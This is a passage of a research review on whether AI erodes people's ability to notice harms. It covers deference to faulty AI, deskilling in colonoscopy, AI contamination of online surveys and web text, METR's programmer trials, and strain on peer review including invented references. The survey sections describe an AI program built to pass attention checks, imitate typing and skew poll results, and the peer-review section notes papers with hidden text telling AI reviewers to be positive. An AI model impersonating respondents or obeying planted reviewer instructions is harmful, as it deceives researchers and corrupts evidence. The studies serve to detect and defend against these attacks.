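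In the second experiment, a 30-second limit on each question lowered scores but did not change the pattern. In the third, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. But the faulty AI still lowered their accuracy, from 64.2% without AI to 45.5%. The experiment combined payment and feedback, so it cannot show which helped.

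If the result was due to the feedback, it is less encouraging for social harms than for puzzles. Participants learned of each mistake within seconds, but somebody who accepts a wrong explanation of why her town's asthma rate has risen may never learn that it was wrong.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its errors, while people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were more likely to catch them. A third factor might explain these correlations. As Shaw and Nave acknowledge, everyone took part in a single session with one kind of puzzle, so the experiments do not show whether people would learn to distrust a faulty assistant over months of use.

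### Evidence on lost skill

Doctors who perform colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the video. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of whether doctors found fewer adenomas in colonoscopies done without AI once AI had become part of their routine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence on the question. The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without AI, a fall of 6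 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study's main weakness is that it was not randomized. The season, the mix of patients or some other factor may have differed between the two periods. For instance, if the doctors tended to use AI for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, the detection rate in the remaining patients would fall even if the doctors' skill had not changed. Three months is also a short time, and a small decline might reflect a habit that doctors could quickly break.

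If the loss is real, the doctors would have had difficulty noticing it, because a bowel with a missed adenoma looks healthy to the doctor who missed it. The researchers found the decline by counting results over many examinations, which was possible only because the doctors still did some examinations without AI. A clinic that used AI for every patient could not measure the loss.

In the same field, however, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with AI later performed better on quality measures than those who had learned conventionally. They compared only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that evidence on whether doctors improve or lose skill over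 time is still scarce.

AI's effect on skill may depend on what it does for the learner. In *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (Gousopoulos, 2026), 270 secondary-school pupils worked on how a community should respond to climate change. One group investigated the question with an AI that asked for evidence and raised counterarguments but would not make the decision for them. Another did the same investigation with printed questions and a teacher's help, and a third had ordinary lessons. All three groups improved, and the AI group improved most. In the AI group, pupils who more often checked the AI's claims against the sources improved more.

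Gousopoulos assigned whole classes rather than individual pupils, so a good teacher or a lively class could account for part of the difference. The pupils also had a lesson on checking AI before they started and used it only under supervision, whereas most people use AI with neither.

### When offloading is efficient

Cognitive offloading can be useful, as when saving passwords on a computer frees memory for other things. In *AI as Part of Self*, a position paper without data, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue that writing, arithmetic and mechanical tools often led people to reorganize and specialize their thinking rather than think less well. They expect generative AI to be different because it explains, weighs evidence and recommends actions, and so takes over some of the judgment that people would use to check it. A calculator, by contrast, leaves its user to decide which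 sum to do. The researchers see the danger in delegating without rules, such as rules for when the AI must give its reasons or state its uncertainty.

The experiments support the case for offloading more than the word "surrender" suggests. Based on the scores in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to AI would raise average accuracy as long as the AI were right more than about 36% of the time. If it were right on half of the questions, the average score would be about 51%, compared with 46% without AI.

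Medicine has a similar trade-off. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a trial of 795 patients at four Danish centres, where doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients with AI and 46.6% without. That is about a quarter more, while the Polish doctors found about a fifth fewer when they worked without AI. If both effects held in one clinic, AI would increase the total number of patients with detected adenomas once doctors used it in more than about 44% of examinations. (The two studies covered different patients, so this is only a rough guide, and recent studies of everyday practice have questioned the benefit of AI.)

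But average accuracy can mislead us about how well people notice errors and losses. An AI that is right 95% of the time would make most people more accurate overall, but would still leave them less accurate than unaided people on the remaining 5%. Scattered errors would do limited harm, but if they clustered in one subject, such as the effects of AI itself, people could become worse informed about that subject even as they became better informed about nearly everything else.

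People can also offload beliefs. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) describe how an AI's answer can help form a belief that a person acts on and that continues to guide her reasoning. A newcomer to a city might ask a chatbot where to buy food, keep going to the expensive shop it names, and gradually come to see herself as the kind of person who shops there. Guingrich and colleagues note that people can depend on AI in this way and still feel that they made up their own minds. If so, asking people whether AI has changed their views would miss many cases. The paper defines belief offloading but gives no evidence of how often it happens.

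### From individuals to a society

A society may need only one person to notice a harm. If five people each tried to answer one of the film questions independently, at the success rates in the experiment without stakes, the chance that at least one would be right is about 81% without AI and 41% with the faulty AI. For the reasoning puzzles, the chance falls only from 95% to 85%. Faulty AI can therefore make individuals much less accurate while only slightly reducing a group's chance of finding the answer, if the problem is not too hard.

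This calculation assumes that the others listen to the person who is right. In the film experiment, she would face four colleagues who were wrong, with an average confidence of 76.

These studies also tested different skills from the ones people use to notice social harms. A doctor who finds fewer adenomas may still notice that her patients arrive with worse information than before. Statisticians, inspectors and reporters do much of the work of detecting these harms, and they may scrutinize AI more closely than people recruited for a laboratory study or an online survey. METR's programmers were fairly critical of the AI, accepting fewer than 44% of its suggestions, but they still misjudged whether it saved them time. This suggests that expertise protects people better against particular errors than against a mistaken overall impression.

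Knowing the limits of one's knowledge is a more general ability, so a lasting loss of it would matter much more. But the film experiments show no sign of such a loss. Many of the participants probably used chatbots in daily life, yet those who had to work alone still declined to answer up to 44% of the questions, and their confidence matched their scores. AI seems to have changed people's behaviour while they had access to it, without removing the ability. Since nobody ran the same test before chatbots existed, a modest loss could have gone unnoticed.

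These experiments are consistent with the knowledge-collapse model's assumption that people put in less effort when AI advises them. They do not show how much less a whole community learns as a result.

### What a multi-year study would have to show

A convincing study would randomly assign workplaces or schools to receive AI now or several years later, and test everyone at intervals without AI. The tests would include planted errors, because researchers can seldom tell from ordinary work how many errors people miss. Participants would also estimate their own scores each time.

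The worry about self-concealing harm holds only if people with AI find fewer planted errors over the years, relative to people still waiting for it, and don't lower their estimates of their own ability to match. If their scores fell and they knew it, they would have lost a skill but could still ask for help. If their scores held up when they worked alone but they trusted AI too much when they had it, better warnings and interfaces might be enough.

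The study would also have to test teams, since colleagues may catch what one person misses. Researchers could plant a problem that no single task reveals, such as a slow rise in complaints from one district, and record whether anyone raised it. At the end, they could take AI away for a few months to see whether the ability returns, as it might if people were only out of practice.

Such a study would need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in adenoma detection from 28.4% to 22.4%, researchers need about 820 examinations in each group. For a fall half as large, they need about 3,400 in each group, and still more because examinations by the same doctor tend to have similar results. Detecting a loss of half a percentage point a year would take either a very large study or a very long one.

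The tests would have to stay comparable while the work changed. A programmer in five years may have no reason to write code by hand, so a poor score on that task would not mean she had become worse at noticing faults in code. Researchers would do better to test whether people can tell that a result is wrong than whether they can produce one themselves. Keeping the waiting group away from AI for that long might be even harder, since its members could open a chatbot on their own phones.

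## Is AI spoiling the surveys, texts and comparison groups used to measure its effects?

AI has affected these sources to very different degrees. Most big survey panels still seem to consist mainly of people, although software can now answer a survey well enough to pass the usual checks. Text on the open web is no longer a clean record of how people write. The loss of comparison groups may be the most serious, because some of the people who use AI most are no longer willing to work without it, so researchers can't measure what it does for them.

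### A program that answers surveys

Most online surveys recruit people through companies that pay panels of volunteers small sums. Researchers filter out careless answers with attention checks, such as a question that tells the reader to select "strongly agree". Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested whether an AI system could pass for a careful human respondent.

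Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, wrote a program that reads each page of a survey, puts the questions to a language model and enters the model's answers. A prompt of about 500 words instructed the model to imitate a person whose age, income, education and home state changed with each run. The program recorded earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. It also paused as if reading, moved the mouse and typed letter by letter, with occasional typos.

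Westwood gave the program 20 attention checks 300 times each. It made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. Some researchers try to catch AI with tasks that are easy for a language model and nearly impossible for a person, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. The program declined to attempt 97.7% of these.

He then told the program to favour one political party. The share of its fake respondents who preferred the Republican candidate for president in 2028 moved from 38% to 97% or 1%, depending on which party it was told to favour, while their stated party affiliation barely changed. For seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign, he calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead. So few would have been enough because the race was close, and a one-point lead in a poll of 1,600 people is only 16 people.

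When Westwood repeated a known experiment on public support for military strikes, the program also guessed the study's purpose correctly in 85% to 96% of cases. A program that can identify the hypothesis can give answers that support it, so a researcher testing whether chatbots make people lonelier might find support for her theory even if it is wrong.

All of this shows what AI can do, but Westwood acknowledges that nobody has a precise measure of how much AI fraud is going on. He tested the program on surveys he had set up himself, and he writes that a real attacker would also have to create false accounts and get panels to select them. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Leib Litman, a co-founder of the survey company CloudResearch, compares the test to taking money from a piggy bank and a real attack to taking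 it from a bank vault.

### The dispute over how often it happens

In 2026 a team led by Andrew Gordon, a behavioural scientist at the survey company Prolific, looked for AI programs among real respondents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the team flagged fewer than 1% of around 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 from a thirteenth. The thirteenth was Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid tasks. (The abstract of the study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, describes 13 samples from 10 platforms, so "companies" is not quite right, and it gives a range of 11% to 16% for MTurk.)

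Even the flagged responses may not have come from modern AI. They were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while three chatbots that the team tested on the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. Gordon thinks most of the flagged cases were old-fashioned scripted bots.

Prolific paid for the study. Gordon and one other author work for the company, and a third used to advise it. The remaining authors are academics who told Retraction Watch that the company had not paid them for their contributions. The study also relied on a detector that Prolific built and now offers to its customers. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) describes the company's own test of the detector, in which 125 people and five AI programs, each run 25 times, took the same survey. The detector classified every person and every AI run correctly.

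The perfect score on that test doesn't rule out a true miss rate of 1% or 2%, which would often produce no misses in 125 attempts. The result also can't show how the detector would do against a program unlike those five. Prolific drew the 125 people from its own panel, picking those with the highest approval ratings on the assumption that they were human.

Westwood declined an invitation to join the study. He pointed to Prolific's financial stake and objected that nobody can verify the findings because the company has not made the detector available to outside researchers. Prolific's customers can run it on their own surveys but cannot see how it works.

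Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about Westwood in *Reply to Westwood*, arguing that he treats separate practices as one. Some people ask a chatbot for help with an answer. Others might give a program the link to a survey and let it complete the whole thing, as Westwood demonstrated. It would be much harder for a program to hold a panel account by itself and take survey after survey while the company checks its identity, device and behaviour over time. They add that Westwood withheld his code, so nobody can reproduce his central results. The journal that had published Westwood rejected their reply in May 2026. David Rothschild once advised Prolific, and he and Gordon co-wrote both the reply and the Prolific study.

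Each side therefore relies on a tool that the other cannot examine. Secrecy is reasonable because publishing a detector helps people evade it, but it means outsiders must choose between the two sides' claims without being able to check them. The two sides disagree less about the present than the headlines imply. Westwood agrees that the most common kind of fraud is probably still people rushing through surveys for money.

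### An audit with people in the room

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) addressed the problem Prolific's test had left open by having 211 people take their survey in person, so they knew these respondents were human. They tried 12 tests and kept the five that nearly all of these people passed and that commercial AI programs often failed. One looked for typing that was too fast, too even or too sparse. Another hid an instruction in transparent text, which a program reads but a person doesn't see. They counted anyone who failed at least one of the five as possible AI.

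| Sample | Respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| People in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

Prolific's figure does not differ significantly from the in-person one. The ranking broadly supports Gordon's team, but most of the rates are far higher than theirs. The tests probably account for much of the gap, because people who look up answers or paste them in from elsewhere can also fail. These figures are better read as a measure of responses that researchers should doubt than as a count of machine responses.

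Zhang and colleagues also invited experts to build programs that would escape detection. Six programs whose designers knew nothing about the survey's contents all failed. A seventh, whose designer knew every test and could practise on the survey, was never caught, though it did not attempt one of the five tests. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1.

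Someone cheating to collect survey payments wouldn't accept a $5 loss on every survey, but someone trying to move a poll might. The 52 fake respondents in Westwood's calculation would cost about $324, though the manipulator would also have to get 52 accounts into the sample.

The cost of running AI programs may not protect surveys for long. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, tested nine programs early in the year. Three of them ran on one powerful desktop computer and cost nothing to use except electricity, yet they performed about as well as the commercial ones. All nine failed at least one check, but no single check caught them all. Written answers in the respondent's own words separated people from programs best. Cheap programs can therefore still be detected for now, and the program that evades detection is expensive.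 Rilla and colleagues conclude that the low rates of AI responses found today are a poor guide to the future.

Surveys that anybody can open through a public link are already vulnerable to fake responses written by AI. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that foot-care researchers launched in September 2025, expecting about 60 responses. They had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected AI had written most of the new responses. The researchers noticed the problem because the jump was so large. If somebody had added 30 fake responses over a month, they might well have published them.

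### People who ask a chatbot for help

None of this measures how often real people get a chatbot to answer surveys for them. Earlier estimates ranged from 0% to 35%, and all of them relied on AI detectors or people's own reports. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) observed it directly in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They collected chat histories and survey records donated by 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and looked for chats that took place during a survey.

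ChatGPT contributed to 1.0% of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, with no detectable rise over that period. Twenty-one of the 408 workers accounted for 64% of the cases. Researchers almost always paid for the work, including in all 60 decided cases where the chats showed that the study had prohibited AI.

This is the best evidence on the question, but about three-quarters of the donors also used other AI services, whose records the researchers did not collect. People who had cheated a lot might also have been less willing to donate, although people who refused to share survey records used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed.

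The study also tests how accurately people report their own AI use. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11% said they had ever used AI to help with a study, and a method that hides individual answers put the figure at 14%. Among the donors, 68% had done so at least once. If the donors were typical of weekly ChatGPT users, who made up 63% of the workers surveyed, the true figure would be at least 43%. People may forget or under-report their use, but the 68% may also be too high. The average donor had about 1,750 submissions, so software that wrongly flagged one submission in a thousand would give that donor one or two false flags. The researchers checked the software by hand on only 100 submissions. Errors that small would hardly alter the conclusion that few submissions involve help from AI.

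AI use is less rare on some tasks. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. This doesn't prove they used AI, but people are clearly more tempted to use it when they have to write a paragraph than when they can answer with a click.

### What contamination does to a result

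Suppose an experiment has a true effect of 0.40 standard deviations, and 10% of the answers come from AI that ignores whatever the experimenter changed. The measured effect shrinks to 0.36, and detecting it takes about 23% more participants. At the 1% that Sehgal and colleagues observed, the loss is trivial. If the AI instead guesses the hypothesis and gives answers that fit it, the effect looks too large.

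Contaminated surveys can hide a harm or show one that doesn't exist, and estimates of rare harms are more easily distorted. Suppose 2% of people have been harmed by a chatbot, and 1% of the respondents are programs that agree with everything. The survey's estimate will be about 3%. Careless human respondents have already caused errors of this kind. In 2020 an online study by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that Americans were drinking bleach to prevent Covid-19, but researchers who tried to replicate it, including Litman, found serious problems with the data.

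Filtering out suspect answers can create its own bias when the survey is about AI. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, and those who passed gave 1.04. After the researchers removed those who failed, the average for MTurk respondents no longer differed significantly from the average for people surveyed in person. Zhang and colleagues take this to show that AI responses can shift results, which is plausible. But some of those who failed may have been real people who use AI heavily and see nothing wrong with it. Removing them would leave a sample that uses AI less than the population does.

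### Written records after 2022

A record of how people wrote before AI is a baseline for detecting changes in how they write now. One widely used record was wordfreq, a free software library that estimated how often people use each word in more than 40 languages, with sources including Wikipedia, film subtitles, news, books, websites, Twitter and Reddit. In 2024 its creator, Robyn Speer, announced that she would stop updating it because generative AI had "polluted the data", according to Research Live's *Language research project ceases as generative AI has ‘polluted the data’*. She doubted that anyone had reliable information on how people had used language since 2021.

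Suppose people use a word 10 times per million words, and AI uses it 100 times per million. If AI writes a quarter of all text, a count of all the text will show 32.5 uses per million, and the word will seem to have tripled in popularity even though no one has changed their habits. If people then start to pick up the word from AI, the count will rise again, but the count alone won't distinguish people's use of the word from AI's.

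Speer gave other reasons in *Why wordfreq will not be updated*: large-scale text collection had come to look like gathering data for AI companies, site owners had become defensive about it, and she did not want her work to benefit generative AI. So AI ended this record partly by contaminating it and partly by making text collection unwelcome.

The newest estimate, from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), is that about one in four web pages that an automated crawler could reach in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited (credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share has been rising faster each year.

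Raw counts from a detector can be badly wrong. If AI wrote a quarter of all pages, a detector that flags 2% of human pages by mistake and misses 10% of AI pages would flag 24% of the total, which is nearly right. In 2021, when AI had written almost none, the same detector would still flag 2%, nearly all by mistake. The August estimate corrects for these errors, and the uncorrected detector does show far more AI text before 2023 than the corrected figures.

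Other studies give a higher share because they count only newer pages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that AI had written or helped write roughly 35% of newly published websites by mid-2025. Pew Research Center also found 35% among pages in a July 2026 crawl that carried a publication date later than ChatGPT's release. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry such a date, and they are not a random sample. All these figures would be consistent if about two-thirds of web pages were newer than ChatGPT, though the studies used different methods.

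### How far the comparison with lead holds

Kehoe measured lead in people who all carried it. Someone who counts words on today's web is in a similar position and may mistake a typical value for a natural one.

Researchers can get a clean baseline for text far more easily than Patterson could for lead, since he needed a filtered laboratory and ancient bones. Libraries and web archives hold large amounts of dated text from before 2022, almost none of it written by AI. This text can also be used to test AI detectors, because the share a detector flags is roughly its false-positive rate.

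Her position is worse in another respect, because the amount of human writing in a text, unlike the amount of lead in a bone, may not be a definite quantity. If a person drafts a paragraph, has AI polish it and then changes half the words back, there may be no right answer to how much of it is human. The August 2026 estimate reasonably counts pages that AI merely edited along with pages it wrote from scratch, but a different definition would give a different number.

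Text from before chatbots also goes out of date as a baseline for measuring AI's effect on writing. The natural level of lead in the human body was the same in 1965 as in prehistory, so old bones could show what it was. Language, however, changes even without AI, so text from 2021 cannot show how people would be writing in 2026 if nobody had invented chatbots. It will also become less useful for testing AI detectors, because a detector that rarely mistakes 2021 prose for AI writing may start to misjudge the writing of people who have picked up habits from AI.

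Linguists can still record conversations or have people write by hand under supervision to collect new text that AI did not write, but those people will have spent years reading AI text. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* reports Dolezal and colleagues' findings about web pages. To learn whether AI is also making people's own writing more uniform, researchers would need writers whom AI had not influenced.

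### METR's second trial

In METR's trial of early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed that it had saved them time. The trial depended on people who were willing to do half of their tasks without AI. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, and concluded in February 2026 that the data gave an unreliable signal (METR, 2026).

Programmers again listed their own tasks, and each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. This time 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. The ten returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new ones took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out the possibility that AI made no difference.

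METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. Another did none of the tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI.

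Suppose a programmer has 100 jobs of equal length, and AI saves 40% of the time on half of them and nothing on the rest, so the true average saving is 20%. If she keeps 25 of the jobs on which AI helps out of the trial, only 25 of the remaining 75 benefit, and the measured saving falls to about 13%. If she keeps out all 50, it falls to zero. Random assignment cannot correct this, because she chooses which jobs to include before they are assigned.

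By removing comparison groups, dependence on AI can therefore hide its benefits as well as its harms. METR's figures, for example, probably make AI look less useful than it was.

Lower pay also played a part. METR offered $150 an hour in the first trial and only $50 in the second. It believes that programmers' rising expectations of AI mattered more, but both changed between the trials, so the data can't separate their effects. Higher pay might still be enough to recruit a comparison group.

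METR judged three other problems less severe than the selective reporting of tasks. Some programmers ran several AI agents at once and did unrelated work while they waited, so they could not say how long a task had taken. Others chose different kinds of tasks now that they had AI, or produced work of a different quality with it.

Even if every participant cooperated fully, a trial of this kind would have a problem that METR's account does not discuss. It compares a person working with AI to the same person working without it today, after months or years of use. Suppose a job took her 10 hours in 2022, takes 8 with AI now, and would take 12 without AI because she is out of practice. The trial would show that AI saves a third of her time, but compared with 2022 it saves only a fifth. The difference comes from her lost skill, and the more skill she loses, the more useful AI will seem. Nobody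 has shown that this happened to METR's programmers, but the Polish colonoscopy study raises the same possibility for doctors. In both cases, the people working without AI had already been exposed to it.

METR plans to try several other designs. It could run short, intense experiments at higher pay, give everyone the same tasks, or assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing. METR notes that the last design would keep people from withholding individual tasks but would deter even more of the people who dislike working without AI. It would also need more participants to detect an effect of the same size.

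### Comparisons that researchers can still make

Researchers don't always have to ask people to give up AI, because firms, governments and breakdowns sometimes take it away or delay its arrival.

When a firm gives a new tool to its teams at different times, the teams still waiting form a comparison group. Researchers compare the change in the early teams' results with the change in the later teams' results over the same months, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally. The method fails if the firm started with teams that were already improving. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond used this method in *Generative AI at Work*, which followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained the most.

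Their study also looked at outages of the assistant. During these, agents who had worked with it for a while still handled chats faster than they had before it arrived. That suggests they had learned from it, whereas the Polish study suggests a loss of skill. Most of these agents got the assistant before ChatGPT existed, and it drew on the habits of the firm's best agents, so they may have learned more from it than they would from a tool that simply finishes the work.

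A staggered rollout can be used to measure only the effects that appear before the last team gets the tool. If that takes six months, the comparison won't detect a loss of skill that takes three years to appear, because no team will still be without the tool. Outages have a similar limit, since most last only minutes or hours and people can put off hard work until the service returns.

Bans last longer, but people get around them. After Italy's privacy regulator objected to ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, the service was unavailable there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. Their first analysis, of more than 8,000 people, found that Italians' output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. It also found more use of tools for evading online blocks, which may explain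 part of the recovery. A later analysis of more than 36,000 people found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine work. Because the two analyses of the same ban gave rather different results, neither is strong evidence alone. The evasion also matters for any study that treats a country with restricted access as unexposed.

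Supervised exams measure what people can do without AI, however much they used it beforehand. The best example is an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a tutor version that gave hints but not answers, or no AI. Practice scores were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor version than without AI. In the later exam, with no AI allowed, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutor version largely avoided this loss. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less.

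From the practice scores alone, the researchers would have concluded that both chatbots helped. The exam revealed the loss only because some students had practised without AI. In a school where everyone uses AI, the exam would still show what the students could do, but teachers would have to compare them with students from earlier years, who may have had different lessons or teachers, or studied during a pandemic.

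## Is AI weakening the peer review and journalism that turn findings into public knowledge?

AI is already measurably straining peer review, while its effect on journalism is harder to establish. AI search summaries probably reduce publishers' readership, but American newspapers had lost most of their reporters before chatbots existed. Both institutions are part of the fifth step in the chain of detection, in which a finding reaches people who believe it.

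### Cheap papers and expensive checks

Before a journal or conference publishes a paper, several experts, usually unpaid, read it and advise the editors. Suppose an author needs 200 hours to write a paper and four reviewers spend five hours each on it. If AI cuts the writing to 20 hours, the author can write ten papers in the same 200 hours, and reviewing them takes 200 hours instead of 20. The effort of writing also used to discourage people who had little to report.

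Singh calls the oversupply of claims relative to checking capacity "epistemic inflation". He proposes subtracting growth in output from growth in checking capacity. If the result stays negative, he expects overloaded reviewers to judge papers by surface features such as fluency and format. He offers no data of his own, but conferences publish some of the numbers needed for this calculation.

Researchers publish much of their work on AI, including its faults, at a few large conferences. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to about 10,400 in 2022 and 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Another conference, ICLR (2026), reports 19,525 submissions this year, up from about 11,600 the year before. Its 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each.

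Some of this growth would have happened without AI writing tools, because the field has attracted much more money and many more students. The best evidence on the tools' effect comes from a study by Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. Scientists whose abstracts began to show signs of AI writing then posted about a third more papers on arXiv, a site where researchers share papers before peer review, and over 50% more on two similar sites. The comparison is observational, and scientists may start using AI just when they have a lot to write up.

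Kusumegi and colleagues also found that more complex prose went with better results in peer review among papers written without AI, but with worse results among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers who still take polished writing as a sign of careful work will be misled more often. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, cites an estimate that AI had helped write as much as 22% of computer science papers by September 2024.

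### Reviews written by AI

Reviewers use AI too. Pangram, a company that sells an AI-text detector, ran it on the reviews for ICLR 2026, classified 15,899 of them, or 21%, as entirely AI-generated, and found signs of AI in more than half. As a control, the company ran the detector on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and it classified none of them as entirely AI-generated.

The control suggests that false alarms are rare, but reviewers may have picked up phrases from AI since 2022. The detector also measures the style of the writing, as *An analysis of AI generated content* points out. A reviewer who studies a paper for five hours and has AI turn her notes into paragraphs may therefore get the same classification as one who pastes the paper into AI and copies out the answer.

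If AI wrote 21% of reviews and those reviews were spread at random across papers, about 61% of papers with four reviews would have at least one AI-written review, and about 20% would have two or more. Two such reviews may come from the same model, in which case an editor learns much less from their agreement than from the agreement of two people who read the paper separately.

AI assistance in peer review can change which papers are accepted. Giuseppe Russo Latona and colleagues estimated that AI had assisted at least 15.8% of reviews at ICLR 2024. These reviews tended to give higher scores than human reviews of the same paper. For borderline papers, receiving an AI-assisted review raised the chance of acceptance by about 4.9 percentage points. Some authors have tried to influence AI reviewers directly. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 papers on arXiv with hidden text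 instructing AI reviewers to be positive.

### References to works that don't exist

Language models sometimes invent references that look real, with plausible titles and well-known authors. These fake references are unusually easy to count, because it only requires checking whether each cited work exists.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They looked up each title in two large databases, set aside references to non-academic sources, and searched Google Scholar for the rest. Some genuine references fail such a search because they are obscure or contain typing errors. The share that failed was steady until late 2022 and then rose, so they counted only the increase above the earlier level as invented. By August 2025 that increase was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles,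 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a site for social science papers. If those trends held to the end of the year, the four collections they studied gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

A second audit, by Maxim Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet*, found far lower rates. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the two. Topaz and colleagues found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao's rate for PubMed Central implies about one invented reference for every seven papers in mid-2025, roughly 40 times as many as the *Lancet* audit found that year.

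Most of the gap probably comes from the definitions. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with an identifying number, so they missed invented references without one. They counted a reference as fabricated only if its number led to a different work and nobody could find the title. Zhao and colleagues counted every excess missing title, which would include real works if authors now cite more sources that the databases don't cover. The true figure is probably between the two estimates, and both audits show a steep rise.

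AI probably caused most of the increase in invented references. The rise began after ChatGPT's release, and Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in fields and papers with stronger signs of AI writing. But neither audit proves that AI invented any particular reference, and Topaz and colleagues also mention paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) and deliberate manipulation as possible causes.

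Peer reviewers usually miss invented references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, using data from the detection company GPTZero, describes 100 of them in 53 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025, each reviewed by three to five experts. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the share of affected papers at those conferences rose from 0.28% to 2.59% in a year. The problem is smaller in computing education, where *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) identified 30 invented references in 14 papers and calls them "relatively rare in absolute terms".

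Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of the invented references submitted to arXiv pass its moderators, and that 85% of those in a sample of biology preprints remained in the published journal version. Researchers who submitted papers with invented references had published much less than their peers before 2023, and their output has since grown faster than their peers'. Most of these papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones.

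An invented reference suggests that nobody read the source, though the paper's findings may still be true. Zhao and colleagues think a related error, citing a real paper for something it doesn't support, is more common and harder to find.

Invented references may also be becoming harder to detect as papers copy them from one another. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries with no real publication behind them. They warn that this "may begin to erode the mechanisms we have to detect them". Their own audit is vulnerable because its last step accepted a title as real if several papers cited it consistently. An invented title in one paper would fail that test, but the same title copied into five papers could pass. A dependable check has to confirm that the work itself exists.

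### An invented disease

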